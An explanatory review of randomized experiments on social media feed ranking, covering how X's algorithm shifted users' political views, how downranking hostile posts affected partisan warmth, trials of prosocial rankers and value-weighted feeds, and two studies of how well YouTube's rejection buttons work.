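In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this setting to run a trial without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological one. Some people in each group switched and the rest stayed where they were, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching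 ranking on and off separately. These are the effects of switching, in standard deviations:

| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.12 is small, but it shows in the answers to individual questions. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, while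 Democrats' answers barely changed.

The half of the trial that tested switching the ranking off had three times as many participants as the other half, so a lack of data does not explain why switching it off had no effect. Its margin of error on political views was about 0.045, small enough that the researchers would have noticed a shift back of 0.12.

They suggest that the ranking promoted certain kinds of post and that some people then followed accounts they discovered through it. A post in the ranked feed was about 20 per cent more likely to be conservative than one in the same person's chronological feed, and 3 per cent more likely to be liberal. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common and posts by news organisations 58 per cent less common. After seven weeks, 11.7 per cent of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account from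 the researchers' list, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had not.

A chronological feed consists of posts by followed accounts, so these choices still affect it after the ranking is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues examined people's chronological feeds at the end of the trial, including those of people who had been using the ranked feed. Switching the ranking on had raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in these chronological feeds by 9 percentage points. The two groups' chronological feeds had not shown this difference before the trial. Someone who turns ranking off after years of use therefore continues to see posts by accounts that the ranking helped to choose. This may also explain why deactivating Facebook altogether reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment, since people who leave the platform also stop seeing posts there by the accounts they follow.

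The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly, because no participant switched the ranking on and then off again. Opinions might also outlast the posts that prompted them, in which case switching the ranking off would have no quick effect, whatever accounts people followed. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to ranking than people who keep the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

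It is also unclear whether the company intended this shift in users' political opinions. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), regards it as a by-product of ranking by engagement, which amplified conservative posts because they happened to be engaging at the time. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which is consistent with his explanation but does not rule out that the company deliberately favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking raised engagement and changed opinions, but they did not ask people whether they were glad to have seen the posts, so their trial does not show whether ranking left users less satisfied.

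### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole ranking on or off changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension intercepted a user's For You feed on X and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About one post in ten met this standard.

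The trial, a later version of which appeared in Science in 2025, ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. It lasted ten days, of which the first three were for measuring a baseline. For the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added extra ones to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds the extension left alone. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

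| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The effects in the two groups are nearly equal in size and opposite in direction, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. Most participants also said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the intervals nearly reach zero, and the changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the trial.

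Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on engagement. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in their control group, and reshared 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent. If these differences were real, likes would have fallen by 16 per cent and reshares by 38 per cent. A trial of this size can't distinguish losses this large from noise, and platforms care about much smaller ones. More encouragingly, hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, so a platform might lose little by replacing the first kind with the second.

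### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition for rankings that would be good for society as well as for users. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested three winning entries and two rankers of their own on 9,386 people during and after the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously for up to six months:

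- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, but also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took a position more typical of the other side.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
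- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

On average, the five rankers reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Only two rankers had a significant effect individually: Add News (−0.044) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (−0.042). The trial was too small to show that these two were better than the rest.

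Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and the team does not know why. If X's ranking had been maximising active time, an outsider's rearrangement should not have increased it, so at least on X it was apparently possible to reduce hostility without reducing active time.

However, users with the new rankers reported slightly worse experiences, scoring 0.038 standard deviations lower on four questions about their previous two weeks on the platforms. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers were mainly responsible, while the ranker called "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" caused no significant decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, and mentions that the team had little opportunity to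 test and refine the rankers with users. Stray and colleagues add that some rankers replaced posts from accounts people followed with posts from accounts they did not, which may have removed content people valued.

The evidence for the decline in experience is statistically stronger than the evidence for the fall in hostility. Stray and colleagues had named ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one outcome passing the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The fall in hostility passed only that threshold, while the decline in experience also passed the stricter 1 per cent threshold. Well-being, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, even among people who got Add News.

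The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranker, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. People also kept writing posts for the old ranking, so the trial could not measure how a new ranking would change what they post. They might write less hostile posts, or posts that merely imitate what a language model rates as compassionate.

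### Why the trials disagree

These trials can look contradictory, because two of them found no effect on hostility between the parties and two found one. They differ in what the researchers changed, for whom and for how long:

| Trial | What changed | Who took part | How long | Hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off | About 44,000 users of Facebook and Instagram | About three months | No detectable effect |
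| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on or off | 4,965 active users of X | Seven weeks | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved or added | 1,256 partisans on X who saw political posts | Seven days | Fell or rose with exposure |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 9,386 desktop users of three platforms | Up to six months | Small fall |

The most important difference between the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues is probably how much hostile content each change removed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine in ten hostile posts. Turning the ranking off, as Gauthier and colleagues did, removes only about one in six, judging by the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, in which 46 per cent of political tweets were hostile with ranking and 38 per cent without it. If warmth towards the other party rises in proportion to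 the hostile content removed, turning the ranking off would add only about 0.4 degrees, which Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed.

The other half of Piccardi and colleagues' trial fits this account less well. The rise from 38 to 46 per cent is about a fifth, close to the 23 per cent increase that lowered people's warmth toward the opposing party by 2.48 degrees, yet switching X's ranking on had no such effect. The confidence interval is wide, so the true figure may be much smaller than 2.48. The posts that the extension added were also more extreme than an ordinary hostile tweet, since each had to express at least four of the eight attitudes.

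The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current events, which people may revise in weeks, but none in party loyalty, which is usually stable for years. The two re-ranking trials also reported different measures. The 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' trial is a rise in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points in Stray and colleagues' trial is a narrowing of the gap between the parties, partly because people cooled towards their own side. Despite this difference, Stray and colleagues compare the two figures as a sign that the findings replicate.

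None of the four trials showed an improvement without a drawback or an unreported outcome. Turning the ranking off reduced engagement and did not measurably reduce users' hostility. Moving hostile posts down reduced hostility, but Piccardi and colleagues did not establish whether users preferred the result, and users surveyed by Stray and colleagues reported a worse experience. Rankings built on users' own answers did better on satisfaction, as with Meta's survey model for Reels, but no political results were reported for that test. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users asked for, the feeds became less angry but contained fewer posts from the other political side.

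### Feeds ranked by chosen values

A platform could let users, rather than researchers, decide which posts are good for them. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed around the 19 values, such as caring and novelty, that Epstein and colleagues had used to audit X. A language model again labels the values in each post, but here the user sets a weight for each value, which can be negative. A value formula then scores each post, using the strength of each value in place of the predicted actions.

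Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 2 and novelty a weight of −1. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser, rated 3 for caring and 1 for novelty, scores 5. A stunt video rated 0 for caring and 4 for novelty scores −4, regardless of how many people are likely to click on it.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the researchers re-ranked each person's X feed by that person's values, showed it beside the original without labels, and asked which was which. People could tell the two feeds apart, but found it harder as they combined more values. One likely reason is that the weights partly cancel out, for example when a post scores well on one chosen value and badly on another.

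The new order was almost unrelated to the old one. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06. Tau is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. At 0.06, the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53 per cent of the time. A low tau does not by itself show an improvement, since shuffling a feed at random would give a tau of about 0. The recognition test is the evidence that the new order reflected people's choices.

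The experiments did not test whether people were happier with such a feed or would keep using it. A person who values caring may still find a feed full of it tiresome after a week. Testing this would take a trial like Stray and colleagues', with one ranker that used each person's own weights.

### Buttons for unwanted videos

Most platforms already offer a simpler control, a button for rejecting a recommendation. Two studies of YouTube's buttons, both using data from 2022, reached very different conclusions.

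Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers for its study *Does this button work?*. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing it secretly sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a video that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube later recommended to the same volunteer. If the two were too similar, the assistants counted the later video as a bad recommendation.

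In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or right-wing politics, then used a single method up to 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. The researchers compared the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations before and after these attempts.

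| Method | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removing videos from the watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the account disliked |

Repetition probably explains much of the gap. The automated accounts repeatedly used the same button on the same topic, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them. Even if each click removed only 5 per cent of the remaining recommendations on a topic, 40 clicks would remove 87 per cent.

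The accounts also did nothing else. A person who rejects one horror video may watch another that evening, which gives YouTube conflicting evidence about what the person wants. Volunteers in Mozilla's comparison group could still use YouTube's own buttons, as Liu and colleagues point out, and this would have made the buttons look less effective. Kaplan and colleagues' audit of TikTok, which also used automated accounts that rejected every video on a topic, found a large effect too.

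The two studies also looked at different parts of the site. The 88 per cent applies only to the homepage. In the list beside a playing video, Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any method, probably because the current video largely determines that list. Mozilla's figures combine both places. *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's fuller account of the experiment, also reports that feedback worked somewhat better on the homepage.

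The studies disagree about which button is best, and this is harder to explain. In the automated accounts, "Don't recommend channel" removed nearly all videos from the rejected channels but not those from other channels on the same topic, whereas "Not interested" reduced both. Mozilla found the channel button most effective. Its method would favour that button, because it looked for videos similar to a rejected one and these often come from the same channel, but the button also did best when the two videos came from different channels. Chance may partly explain the result from the automated accounts, since each percentage for a topic and method rests on about 50 recommendations from five accounts. For example, "Not interested" reduced atheist videos from 42 to 2 per cent of recommendations, a fall from 21 videos to one.

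YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the buttons. In a statement reported by 9to5Google, the company said the buttons "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so might create echo chambers. That aim is reasonable, but the automated accounts' homepages suggest that a persistent user can filter out most of a topic anyway.

Few users are likely to be that persistent. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44 per cent of American adults who use YouTube did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. People do send more feedback when it is easier to give. Mozilla's volunteers sent feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched when they had the one-click button and 37 times when they had only YouTube's own controls. A few very active people made that difference statistically uncertain, but it was clear among volunteers who had sent feedback no more than 50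 times, whose rates were 50 with the button and 23 without it.
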